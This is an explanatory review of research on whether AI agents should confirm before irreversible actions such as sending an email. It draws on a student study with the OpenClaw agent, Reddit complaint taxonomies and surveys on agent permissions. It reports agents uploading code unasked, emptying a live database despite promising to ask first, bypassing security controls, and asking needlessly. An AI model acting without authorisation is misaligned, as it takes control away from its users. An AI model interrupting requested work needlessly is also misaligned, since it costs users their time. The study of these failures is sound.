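# Should an AI agent ask again before an irreversible action the user requested?

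## What it means for an agent to ask before acting

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a browser or a file system. A chatbot leaves its user to decide what to do with the text it writes, but an agent can send that text itself and, with the right tools, pay for a flight, post in public or delete a folder. Many designers therefore add a confirmation step, in which the agent shows a pending action and waits for the user to approve, change or refuse it. Engineers say that a system has a human in the loop when a person must decide before it continues.

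Few people would object to an agent asking first when it came up with the action itself. The question is harder when the user has already requested the action. Suppose a student tells an agent to email a professor for clarification about a project, based on some meeting notes, and to send the email once it is written. The agent writes a reasonable email. It could then send the email as instructed, or show it to the student and ask. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 students much the same task, with an agent that sent the email without showing it to them first.

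### From instruction to delivery

The student's instruction is a request, which a user usually gives before the exact action exists. From it, the model makes a plan to open the notes, work out what is unclear, find the professor's address, write the email and send it. Mistakes can enter the plan without any sign of trouble. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting.

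The next step is the draft, which in Gmail is an unsent message that software can replace with a new version, as Google's *Create and send draft emails* explains. The professor doesn't know about it. To send the email, the model issues a tool call, a structured command that names a tool and supplies its inputs, in this case the recipient, subject and body. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets the model choose and make these calls by itself, though its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse them. According to Google's *Create and send email messages*, a program can either send a saved draft or send a message directly. If the agent sends the message directly, there is no draft in the mailbox for the student to find.

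The best time for an agent to ask is just before it makes the tool call, when the text and recipient are settled but nothing has left the student's account. Software outside the model can hold the call at that point. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools and either forwards each call, blocks it or asks the user to decide.

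After a person presses Send in Gmail, an Undo button stays on the screen for five seconds, or for up to 30 if the user changes a setting, according to Levine's (2023) *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. This is an undo window, a short delay after the order to act during which the user can still cancel. Gmail holds the message back for those few seconds and cannot recall it once it is sent, according to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that there is no other way to get a message back. The button appears on Gmail's own screens, and a student who has handed the job to an agent has not pressed Send and may not be looking. Unless the agent's designer adds a delay and a notice, the tool call is the student's last reliable chance to stop the email.

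### Request and approval

An approval is the user's consent to one exact action, with its final text, recipient or amount. The student has requested an email but has not approved one, because there was no text to approve when they made the request. Many different emails would satisfy the instruction, including some the student never agreed to. One could quote a teammate's complaint from the meeting notes, and another could admit that the group has not started work.

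Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that better models will not close this gap, because some of the deciding information is missing from the prompt. That seems right, but an agent can learn a good deal from context. Bansal and colleagues imagine one that has to find papers by "Peter Clark" and picks the Peter Clark who works in the user's field. Similarly, an agent that had read the student's earlier mail would probably get the tone right. It would have more trouble predicting second thoughts, which people often have only when they see the words.

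*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) defines approval strictly for customer-service agents. Software separate from the model displays the exact pending action, and the customer's confirmation covers that action once. If the action or its consequences change, the customer has to confirm again. Answering a question doesn't count as confirmation, so a customer who explains why they want to cancel has not yet authorised the cancellation. By the same standard, a student who tells the agent which meeting the notes came from has not approved the email.

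Yan makes a related distinction between what a task requires and what the user wants the agent to check first. Booking a ride to the airport is part of a trip the user ordered, but the user may still want the agent to ask before paying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, likewise recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

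An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for, such as by phoning the airport in Yan's experiment when the task included no call. Sending the professor's email is not overreach, because the student asked for it, but the student may still wish that the agent had checked first. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is a user's regret that an agent acted without approval even though the result was good.

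When the user supplies the words, requesting a message is almost the same as approving it. If someone dictates "running ten minutes late" to a phone and names the recipient, asking again can catch little except a misheard word or a change of mind. Rees (2026) writes in *Send Text Messages via Siri Automatically without Confirmation* that Apple's voice assistant Siri still repeats a dictated message and asks before sending it by default, and warns that frequent users may find this step annoying. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes the setting that turns it off.

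### Irreversible and externally visible actions

How much a missing approval matters depends partly on what the user can do afterwards. An action is irreversible if the user cannot fully undo its effect, as with a delivered email, and externally visible if it reaches someone other than the user. The professor's email is both, but an action can be one without the other. The delete method in Google's *Gmail API . users . drafts* removes a draft immediately and permanently, without moving it to the trash, and nobody else need know the draft existed. Colleagues can see an edit to a shared document, but the user can restore the old text.

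*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible effects of actions on a phone into categories, and treats reversibility and impact on other users separately. The 12 specialists who helped refine the taxonomy in workshops concluded that reversibility was far more complicated than the first version allowed. Some messaging apps let a user retract a message, but only for two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before it ships, but has to send the goods back afterwards. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as the editing history of a restored document. An action that other people see is often harder to undo than it looks in the software, because correcting a paragraph doesn't make a colleague forget the wrong version.

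Even trained people disagree about which actions are irreversible. When pairs of annotators labelled the same recorded phone actions for Zhang and colleagues, they agreed on reversibility only 55.5 per cent of the time. A rule such as "ask before irreversible actions" therefore leaves much room for disagreement about when an agent should ask.

Developers still have to turn these properties into labels that software can read. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool can carry one hint that it is destructive and another that it deals with outside entities. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that such hints are most commonly used to trigger confirmation prompts, for example before a tool deletes files. This scheme fits email badly, because sending adds a message and destroys nothing. An honest developer could therefore mark an email tool as non-destructive, and an application that asks only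 about destructive tools would send the professor's email without asking.

### Ways of asking

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, whose approaches vary widely. Five designs cover most of the options for the student's email, and a product can combine several of them.

The bluntest way to ask is a blocking prompt. The agent halts, asks whether it may send an email to the professor, and does nothing until the student answers. Wang and colleagues analyzed 21 agent products up to April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval at the moment of action. What the student approves depends on what the prompt shows. If it asks only "Allow the agent to use email?", the student consents to a kind of action without having seen the text of the email.

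A preview shows the exact action before it happens, often with a way to change it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the log of an office email agent that pauses to preview the finished email and waits for the person who started the job to respond. That person asks for a different event date, and the agent starts rewriting the email. Under the rule in *Authorization Closure Graph*, the new version would need its own approval.

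An undo window lets the action go ahead unless the student objects in time, so silence counts as consent. This suits someone who is watching the screen, but does little for someone who gave the job to an agent so they could step away.

With a standing rule, the user chooses in advance to allow a whole kind of action, forbid it, or have the agent ask each time. Siri's setting for sending messages without confirmation is one example. Yan had one group of participants set such rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a later prompt. An "allow" rule settles it, but it also covers emails the student has not yet thought of, so it is even less like approval of a particular email than the original request was.

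In automatic review, a model decides whether to let an action run or refer it to the user. In Yan's version, the model used the user's task, the situation and a description of each action to approve 8 of 18 actions and refer the other 10 to the participant. The reviewing model compares the action with the request, and in the case of the professor's email, the student did ask for it to be sent. The check may well catch a wrong address, but it has very little information about whether the student would have liked the wording.

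When an agent asks for approval too often, its user starts paying less attention to the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. Bansal and colleagues want agents to get permission before costly or irreversible steps, and suggest that they should perhaps take other steps without asking. They describe a social media agent that reports every small change, until its user overlooks the one notice that mattered. A designer has to weigh approval fatigue against the harm of a mistake, such as sending the wrong email.

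### Expectation, preference and behaviour

"Do users want the agent to ask?" can mean several things, and the evidence does not give the same answer to each.

One question is whether users expect an agent to ask before acting, such as whether the student who told it to send the email expected it to pause first. The cleanest test would be to have people predict what the agent will do before it acts. Failing that, researchers can let an agent act and record who is surprised. "Expect" can also express a demand, since a student can believe that an agent ought to check while knowing that it will not. Pochampally and colleagues had participants rate, after each task, how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. That rating measures a preference, and the study's evidence about expectations comes mostly from written comments.

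Surveys, interviews and invented scenarios are the natural way to find out what people say they prefer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used invented scenarios to study how people decide what data an agent may use. The method can cover many kinds of action with little effort, including ones too risky to try out. But respondents can say yes to more confirmation without experiencing the interruptions that real prompts cause. The order of the questions also affects the answers. The same paper cites earlier research in which opening questions about privacy made participants more cautious for the rest of the study.

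To learn what people do when an agent asks, researchers have to show them prompts or collect records from products in use. Yan's participants first said how they would want an agent to handle some example actions, then supervised an agent through a simulated day. What happened matched their earlier answers only about three quarters of the time, both for participants who decided on every action and for those who had an automatic reviewer. The experiment put nobody's real mailbox at risk, which may have made participants more willing to approve actions. Records from working products don't have this weakness, but researchers can't tell from a log whether the student who pressed Approve had read the email.

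## The student study in which an agent sent an email without a preview

Pochampally and colleagues ran their study at Virginia Tech with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read and write files, execute commands, browse the web and send messages. They began with a screening survey of 64 students, 70 per cent of whom used AI tools every day. In the survey, 42 per cent were comfortable sharing control with automated systems, 33 per cent preferred mostly manual control and 6 per cent wanted to delegate fully. The researchers then chose 20 undergraduates from this pool with varied AI experience and attitudes to control. All 20 studied computer science and had used ChatGPT. Twelve had at least tried a tool that takes actions, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable.

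Each participant received $20 for a session of about 45 minutes on the researchers' machine, which held invented documents and a test email account. They worked through five tasks in a fixed order, each with a written scenario and a goal to reach with the agent. After each task they answered seven questions on five-point scales. These covered how successful the agent was, how much they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, how useful it would be in real life, how well they had understood, before it acted, what it would do, how much they wanted approval prompts, and how strongly they felt they needed to check the result by hand. They also wrote down what was most confusing or risky about the task.

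### What the students reported

The table gives the researchers' own labels for each task and the average ratings out of 5.

| Task, in order | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
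| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

After the email task, almost all participants wanted the agent to ask for approval. With 20 people, an average of 4.65 and a standard deviation of 0.81 are possible only if sixteen chose 5, two chose 4, one chose 3 and one chose 2. Trust changed less. It averaged 3.10, just above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant had become unsure of the agent but did not actively distrust it.

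The statistical results are also stronger for approval than for trust. Pochampally and colleagues used a Friedman test, which checks whether the same people rate several conditions differently, and found differences between tasks on both trust (χ² = 16.08, p = .003) and approval (χ² = 34.95, p < .001). Kendall's W, which measures how far participants agree in ranking the tasks, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was .20 for trust and .44 for approval. In pairwise comparisons, the wish for approval was significantly higher for the email than for every other task. Trust was significantly lower for the email than for the file search, the internship comparison and the submission check, but the researchers do not list a significant difference between the email and the schedule.

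The direct comparison between the email and the submission check showed large effects for trust (r = .64, p = .005) and approval (r = .77, p < .001). Ratings of supervision, advance understanding and the need for manual checking did not differ reliably across the five tasks. The students wanted a chance to stop the email, but apparently did not feel that it had demanded much closer watching.

The participants' written answers support the same conclusion. Two researchers sorted the answers by theme and agreed on 91 per cent of their labels. They applied the label "sent-without-asking" to all 20 answers about the email and "wanted-preview" to 18 of them. After the submission check, by contrast, participants mostly wrote that they would look over the file themselves.

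In a closing survey, 15 of the 20 participants asked for better previews before actions, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. The statement "prefer to approve important actions" scored 4.60. Eighteen participants considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but nobody ruled out using it, and willingness to use it in future with the right safeguards scored 4.45.

### Why P18 wanted to see the email

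One participant, P18, came closest to addressing whether an agent should ask again. P18 acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should review it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

P18 objects to losing the chance to decide, but doesn't accuse the agent of a mistake or name anything that needed changing. A student might know, for instance, that a professor has little patience for excuses, but remember it only when reading a sentence that explains why the group is behind.

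Users of an email-writing tool described a similar difficulty in *PersonaMail* (2026). One said they usually had to work out their own intent before changing a passage. Others could tell that a passage read awkwardly but did not know how to fix it, and found it easier to choose between alternatives. If people partly discover what they want to say by looking at a draft, even a carefully worded request made beforehand cannot include everything they want.

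A confirmation step would therefore help P18 only if it showed the finished text. P18's reason doesn't support asking again once the student has read that text and told the agent to send it, because they would have nothing new to consider.

### Delegation regret and its neighbours

Another participant, P3, thought it might be risky to let OpenClaw send the email without a check, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided." Pochampally and colleagues developed the idea of delegation regret from answers like this, in which people approved of the result but were uncomfortable that the agent had gone ahead.

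The researchers distinguish delegation regret from two better-known problems. In a trust violation, the system produces something wrong or harmful and the user loses confidence in it, so the remedy is better output or clearer signs of how reliable the output is. In automation surprise, a term from aviation research, the system may act correctly but the operator is confused about what it did or why, so the remedy is to make its behaviour easier to understand. Delegation regret, on their account, involves neither bad output nor confusion, so better writing or a fuller explanation would not help. The user needs to know about the action beforehand and be able to refuse it.

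The difference from a trust violation is clear enough, but the difference from automation surprise is harder to maintain. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces these surprises to a gap between what a flight crew expects the automation to do and what it does. The crew often notices only when the aircraft behaves abnormally, for example by flying past the point where it should have begun to descend. Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when the automation acts without a person having just directed it to, the person has an incomplete picture of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

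The first condition fits P18's email poorly because P18 had told the agent to send it, but the other two may fit well. A participant who assumed that any email agent would show a draft first misunderstood OpenClaw, and saw nothing on the screen to correct that assumption before the email was sent. That person was surprised in Woods and Sarter's sense, even if they understood a moment later what had happened. Participants gave the email task the lowest score for understanding in advance what the agent would do, 3.20, although the differences between tasks on that question could be due to chance.

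The two explanations lead to different designs. A surprised user might be satisfied to learn that OpenClaw sends whatever it is told to send, and would ask for a draft next time, but a user with delegation regret would still want the agent to pause before sending. One session with an unfamiliar agent isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

In the schedule task, OpenClaw displayed the schedule it had made but also saved it as a file. Eight of the 20 participants wrote that the file had surprised them, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it. Pochampally and colleagues also count this as delegation regret, but they note that the discomfort came from the lack of disclosure. A one-line notice would probably have prevented that discomfort, but it would not have resolved P18's complaint.

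The researchers cite the 4.65 as a sign of regret, but it measures how much participants wanted a prompt. A participant could be happy with how the email turned out and still want a prompt. None of the seven questions asked participants whether they wished the agent had not sent the email.

Researchers have since started to classify failures of this general kind separately from bad output. The taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has a category for agents that reason incorrectly about what they are authorised to do. People disagree about whether sending an email that the user asked for belongs in that category.

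### Other explanations for the result

The study's boldest claim is that users expect a separate approval even when they have explicitly requested the action. All 20 participants had a task that included sending the email, so in one sense they all requested it. But the researchers set the goal, and people following a scenario may not feel that the order was theirs. P18 is also the only participant whom Pochampally and colleagues quote as acknowledging the request. Another participant may have typed "write to my professor about the project" and then watched the agent send the email. That person's complaint would be much easier to defend, because the agent did more than they asked. If the researchers kept the chats, they could count how many participants told the agent to send the email and compare their ratings with those of the rest.

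All 20 participants mentioned the missing check, but the question made that answer likely. It asked for the most confusing or risky aspect of the task, and the agent had just emailed a professor without showing participants the text. Their answers show which risk stood out most, but not how much it bothered them or whether they would have raised it unasked. One of the ratings had also asked about approval prompts, which may have suggested the remedy. The researchers had already asked participants about their concerns before the first task, and 15 had named security and unintended actions.

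The email task averaged 3.70 for success, well below the other four tasks, so some participants may have wanted a preview because they thought the email was poor. The published averages and standard deviations don't show who gave which ratings, but they imply that between five and twelve participants rated the email task 3 or lower for success, so not everyone thought the output was good.

At least eight participants rated the email task 4 or 5 for success, and only four gave less than the top score for wanting approval. So at least four people must have thought the task went well and still given wanting approval the top score, and the true number could be as high as fifteen. Delegation regret predicts this combination of ratings, and it did occur in the study, though it is unclear how often.

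Even the success scores are ambiguous, because participants had no separate scale for the wording of the email. Someone who liked the wording could still have given the whole task a low score because the agent sent the email without a preview, so a low score may not be evidence of bad writing.

#### Irreversibility or something else

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that participants withdrew their trust more because the action was both irreversible and visible to others than because of the stakes alone. They rely mainly on the contrast with the submission check, which they describe as higher in stakes and also irreversible. But OpenClaw submitted nothing in that task. It picked out the file that looked final, checked for missing materials and left the student to decide what to do. Participants had no action to approve, so their low wish for approval is unsurprising.

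The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of reversibility. The researchers gave both tasks the same reversibility label, and the agent's actions differed between them in many other ways as well as in reversibility. They concede that several features changed at once, and make the weaker claim that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the reaction. This is plausible, but no participant saw an agent take a high-stakes action, because the high stakes belonged to a later step that the student would take in person.

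The schedule is a somewhat better comparison, because there the agent did change something without asking. Participants' wish for approval was only 2.55, which fits the idea that people care less about changes that are private and easy to delete. Still, one harmless file is weak evidence for a general rule. Unlike the file, the email was permanent and reached another person, but it also went out under the student's name to somebody who might grade them.

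#### The order of the tasks and the missing comparison

The email always came second, after a simple file search, so it was the first time participants saw OpenClaw do more than look something up. The three tasks that followed may have seemed safe in comparison. Pochampally and colleagues are partly reassured because the email did not stand out in ratings of advance understanding or the need for manual checking. But an early shock could easily make participants want approval more without changing those other ratings. Varying the task order between participants would have dealt with this problem.

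A more serious gap is that no participant used a version of the agent that asked first. They compared an email they had not seen with a confirmation step they had to imagine. The study gives no evidence that a preview would have restored their trust, or that they would have read it carefully. Yan's study gives a reason not to assume either, because its participants' choices under supervision often differed from what they had said beforehand.

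The researchers acknowledge that the result also depends on how one product behaved. OpenClaw agents work from a file of standing instructions, and its published versions differ on whether the agent must ask before sending an email the user requested. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent send requested emails and requires it to ask only about outbound actions the user did not request. Another copy, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, requires it to ask before sending any email. Pochampally and colleagues do not report which instructions their agent had, so it may have followed its maker's policy or ignored it, and participants had no way of knowing which.

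### A minimum, or a first impression?

Pochampally and colleagues expect the general public to react at least as strongly as their participants did, because computer science students are probably more comfortable with agents. The artificial setting also gives some support for this expectation. Because the study used invented notes and a test account, no participant risked embarrassment in front of a real professor or had a private history with the group that the email might have disclosed. Students using their own mail would have more context to include or leave out.

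But technical knowledge could also make users more worried, because a computer science student can easily imagine how an automated email might go wrong, while a less expert user may see no danger until something happens. The ratings can't settle this, since 16 of the 20 participants gave the highest possible answer, which leaves almost no room for another group to show a stronger reaction.

Novelty could also have raised the ratings. The first email an agent sends in someone's name is memorable, but a user who has watched it send fifty good ones may not care to check the next. First impressions of AI systems sometimes fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants initially found an AI that sought a relationship with them more engaging than one that avoided it, by 11 percentage points. Over a month, they cooled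 towards the first and warmed to the second. Companionship is very different from permission to send email, so this result is only a reason to be cautious about relying on a single session.

Some evidence suggests that people don't simply get used to an agent ignoring their wishes about when to ask. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, showed 30 people scripted logs of an agent's behaviour over a week. In one, a user told the agent always to get confirmation before adding anything to a calendar, and it later added a correct entry without asking. Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points out of 5 when an agent that had followed the user's wishes about asking stopped doing so. It fell by a further 0.44 when the agent went against those wishes again.

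However, these readers went through a whole week in one sitting, and the calendar was not theirs. The user in that log had also demanded confirmation, whereas P18 had told the agent to send the email. In the logs where the user had fully delegated the action, trust fell when the agent kept asking. This makes it harder to generalise from P18, because an instruction to send an email could be read as full delegation.

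The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the result is a minimum. That may well be true for new users with real mail, but it could be wrong for experienced users, who would see the confirmation step most often.

### An experiment that could settle it

Pochampally and colleagues call for a factorial experiment that varies reversibility and external visibility independently, so that every combination occurs, while holding the stakes constant. For example, the agent could write the same paragraph about the same student project every time and change only where it puts the text.

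- **Private and reversible:** the agent adds the paragraph to the student's own notes.
- **Private and irreversible:** it replaces the only copy of an old note with the paragraph.
- **Visible and reversible:** it puts the paragraph in a document shared with the professor, before the professor has opened it.
- **Visible and irreversible:** it emails the paragraph to the professor.

Two more features would test the claim about requests. The participant's instruction would include the final step in half of the tasks and stop at writing the paragraph in the other half. Separately, the agent would show the finished paragraph before the final step in half of the tasks. If P18's reason is the main one, people who asked for the final step should want approval much less once they have read the text. If they want it just as much, they must have some other reason.

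These four features make 16 kinds of task, too many for one sitting. Researchers can divide them among participants, as in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), where each person judged eight of 32 scenarios about using AI at work and every scenario was judged about equally often. If 240 people each did four tasks in random order, there would be 960 tasks, and each feature would split them into two sets of 480. Recruiting 240 people is realistic, since *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* used 205 online recruits, though live tasks would cost more than that study's written scenarios.

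The confirmation step should differ between groups of people. One group would use an agent that acts immediately, another would get a bare yes-or-no prompt, and a third would see a full preview that they could edit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a small precedent in which 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens, 20 to a screen, and made 12 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. The study should include the bare prompt because it interrupts people without giving them any information about the text. If it satisfied them as well as the preview did, P18's explanation would look doubtful.

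Better questions would fix much of the original study. Just before the final step, some participants should predict whether the agent will pause, to measure expectation, which the original study did not measure. The others should not be asked, because the question could suggest a pause to them. Afterwards, everyone would use separate scales to rate the text and the agent's decision to act, and say whether they would undo the action if they could. In the preview group, researchers would also count how often people changed or stopped the message. The preview would be of practical use if people changed one email in five, but would mostly provide reassurance if they changed almost none.

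To test whether novelty explains the students' reaction, some participants would have to keep using the agent for several weeks, preferably with their own accounts. Those whose agent never asked for approval would be the most informative. If their wish for approval fell from near the top of the scale to the middle after a few dozen good emails, unfamiliarity would explain much of the 4.65 score. If it hardly changed, designers could no longer attribute the reaction to students using the agent for the first time.

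## What people say they want in surveys, interviews and complaints

The 20 students answered the researchers' questions just after watching an agent send an email. Most other evidence about what people want comes from online complaints, interviews about agents at work, and surveys that describe an agent in writing. These sources cover more people and more kinds of action, but they seldom distinguish an agent that does something its user never mentioned from one that follows an instruction without checking first, so it helps to check what the user had requested in each.

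### Complaints in both directions

The largest collection of complaints comes from *Babysitting AI Agents*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft. They gathered 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote on Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026, in eight communities devoted to AI agents and language models. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect, whether or not the task succeeds. They left out general grumbling and cases where the agent simply lacked the ability to do the task, such as failing to fix a bug.

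The researchers built a first list of failures by reading posts themselves, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds they had missed. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. A model then reviewed every post and found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 of them. The most common failure, with 1,017 instances, was an agent that kept running without making progress.

In one category, the agent does something consequential or hard to reverse when it should have asked, and in the opposite category it asks when it should have gone ahead. The researchers later showed experienced users short stories illustrating each category, and the table includes the one story they published for each category.

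| | Acting without asking | Asking needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' name | Under-escalation | Over-escalation |
| Instances on Reddit | 276 (4.2%) | 81 (1.2%) |
| Published story | An agent makes some small code changes, then uploads them to the project's online copy | An agent that has to split up a large file keeps asking the user to confirm its plan |
| Had the user requested the action? | No | Yes |
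| Severity, from 1 to 5 | Above the average for all categories | 1.93 |

Neither story matches the student's email. In the first, the user had never told the agent to upload anything, so the agent overreached as well as failing to ask. In the second, the user had requested the work and explicitly allowed the agent to edit files, and was annoyed to spend most of the session clicking through confirmations. The second story suggests that people don't want to be asked again about something they requested, but it involves file edits, which a programmer can usually undo, whereas the student can't take back a delivered email.

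The figure of 276 also leaves out some closely related complaints. If a user tells an agent to ask before editing and it doesn't, the researchers count that as violating an instruction, a category with 863 instances. One of their published examples of departing from an agreed plan, a category with 763 instances, is an agent that emptied a live database after saying it would do nothing destructive without asking. The figure therefore undercounts complaints about a missing check, although most of the complaints in the two larger categories may be about other things.

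### Why the Reddit counts do not show how common a failure is

Complaints about acting without asking outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. This ratio doesn't measure how much more often the first problem happens or how much more people mind it, because people choose what to post, and a deleted folder makes a better story than an unnecessary question. Coding communities were also among the largest and most active. The posts don't include a count of the tasks that agents handled well, so they can't be used to calculate how often either problem occurs.

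The labelling adds further uncertainty. Two researchers labelled 95 posts by hand to check the model's labels. The failures the model identified were nearly always real, but it missed about a third of those the researchers had found. It found 62 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the category. Because of these differences, the real ratio in these posts could be anywhere from about 2:1 to more than 5:1.

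The researchers had collected the Reddit posts to identify kinds of failure, and they also tested whether the number of posts about each kind reflected how many people experienced it. In July and August 2026 they surveyed 73 regular users of agents, 45 per cent of whom worked in software engineering and 32 per cent in research. Each person read about five of the categories and said whether they had experienced them. The failures that the most respondents had experienced were different from the ones Reddit users reported most. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

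Memory was also an unreliable guide. At the start of the survey, participants were asked to describe a time when an agent had let them down, but only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of a delegation failure. Nobody mentioned an agent that flattered or apologised too much, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about this failure had experienced it. Other interviews and surveys that rely on memory may have the same weakness. The student study at least avoided it, because participants answered right after each task.

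### How serious the two failures seem

The 73 users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. Needless asking scored 1.93 out of 5 for severity, just below "slightly serious" and significantly lower than the other categories. Acting without asking was among the failures they rated more serious and harder to notice than average, but only bypassing security controls (4.24) and exposing private information (4.14) were significantly more serious than the rest. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category, so small differences mean little.

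Across all 23 categories, participants tended to rate failures as more severe when they thought the failures were harder to notice. This may help explain why acting without approval seems so much worse than asking a needless question. Users notice a needless question immediately but may not notice an uploaded file for days. If this is part of the objection, clearly telling users afterward would make many unapproved actions more acceptable. It would help less with an email, because the user would find out too late to take it back.

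People who had experienced a failure rated it, on average, 0.60 points less serious than people who thought it plausible but had never met it. They also said they were more willing to delegate again. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Another possible reason is that people who suffered the worst failures had given up on agents and so never joined a survey of regular users. The analysis also pooled all the categories, so it doesn't show that people get used to missing checks in particular. Still, it is a reason for caution about surveys that describe an agent to people who have never used one.

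### Who should press send

One such survey, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), is closer to the student's email than the Reddit complaints are. It recruited 300 US adults, only 17 of whom had used a comparable agent. Each participant imagined one of six situations, such as updating colleagues on the messaging service Slack or replying to their mother, wrote the message themselves, and then read about an agent that could do the job. In the Slack story, the participant had told the agent to update the team, and the agent had written a message and was ready to send it. The researchers supplied that request, much as in the student study.

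Of the 300 participants, 63.7 per cent said they would rather review the agent's message than have it sent automatically. Some of their worries resemble the students' reasons for wanting a preview. Eighty-eight feared mistakes, 63 thought the message might not sound like them, and 45 were uneasy about an agent representing them. One participant wanted to proofread anything published under their name because their reputation was at stake.

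Participants also rated their comfort with several ways of dividing the work, from 1 (totally uncomfortable) to 7 (totally comfortable). In two of these, the agent found the information and wrote the message, and the only difference was whether the user or the agent sent it. Zhang, Guo and Li give median ratings for a group of 85 participants who had preferred their own message to the agent's and mentioned privacy when explaining why. The median rating was 6 when the user sent the message and 2 when the agent did. These medians fell to 5 and 1 after the participants had read the agent's message and the researchers had pointed out the private information in it.

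The agent writes the message in both arrangements, so the four-point gap must come from who sends it. These 85 people were fairly happy to use an agent's words as long as they sent the message themselves. But they were the most privacy-conscious people in the study. The gap may be much smaller for two other groups, 122 people in total, who were fairly comfortable with delegating.

#### Wanting to review and reviewing well

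The same study shows that people who want to review a message don't necessarily review it well. The researchers picked agent messages that revealed something most people would consider private, such as telling colleagues about money troubles. Without mentioning privacy, they asked participants whether they preferred their own message or the agent's, or thought both were good. Of the participants, 48 per cent chose the agent's message or said both were good.

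Afterwards, participants rated how harmful it would be to reveal each private detail. On average, their own drafts had included 15.7 per cent of the details they considered harmful to reveal. The messages they chose or accepted included 55 per cent, or 38.4 per cent if "both are good" doesn't count as accepting the agent's version.

Many of these people might have sent the message even after a preview showed them the problem. They were comparing two messages rather than deciding whether to approve one, and the comparison may have drawn their attention to style. Even so, the result weakens the case for confirmation steps as a protection against leaks. It doesn't affect P18's reason for wanting a confirmation step, which did not depend on catching errors.

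#### The same words from a person or an agent

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether people accept less disclosure when an agent does the sharing. In August 2025, 169 adults in the United States judged messages that revealed private information. For each scenario, they read nine versions, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. Some took the role of the sender, and others that of the recipient or the person whose information it was.

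One group of senders said whether they would be comfortable sharing each message themselves, and another said whether they would be comfortable with their AI assistant sharing it automatically. In the second case, the sender had asked the assistant to do the sharing but had not approved any particular message. No participant considered an assistant that drafts a message for the user to send, so the results can't be compared directly with the ratings of 6 and 2.

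Using an assistant made no significant difference to acceptance overall. For messages about the sender's own life, acceptance was somewhat lower with an assistant, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. There was almost no difference for messages about other people. The effect was clearer for identifying details such as names, which participants tolerated less when an assistant shared them. When senders revealed something about themselves, acceptance of messages that named them fell by about 24 percentage points for the general and moderately detailed versions.

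The results may differ from the earlier study's because Guo and colleagues showed participants the exact words each time, whereas the 85 people in the earlier study rated a general arrangement in which an agent would send messages they had not yet seen. If people mind an agent sending a message much less once they have read it, they mainly want to see the text, which was also P18's reason. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, but the experiment at the end of the previous section could test it directly.

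### Purchases and bookings

In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that click and type on a screen as a person would. They went through 1,850 Reddit posts, analysed the 221 that described something going wrong, and interviewed 14 users. Among other things, these users had agents plan trips, book tickets, order takeaway food, shop online and schedule messages.

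The researchers' examples of errors include buying the wrong item or quantity and sending a message to the wrong place. The user has usually requested the purchase or message, but the agent has got a detail wrong. Someone who asked for one meal would not approve an order for three, and a preview showing the item, quantity and price would give them a chance to catch the mistake. This is a more ordinary reason for a confirmation step than P18's, because the user knew all along what they wanted.

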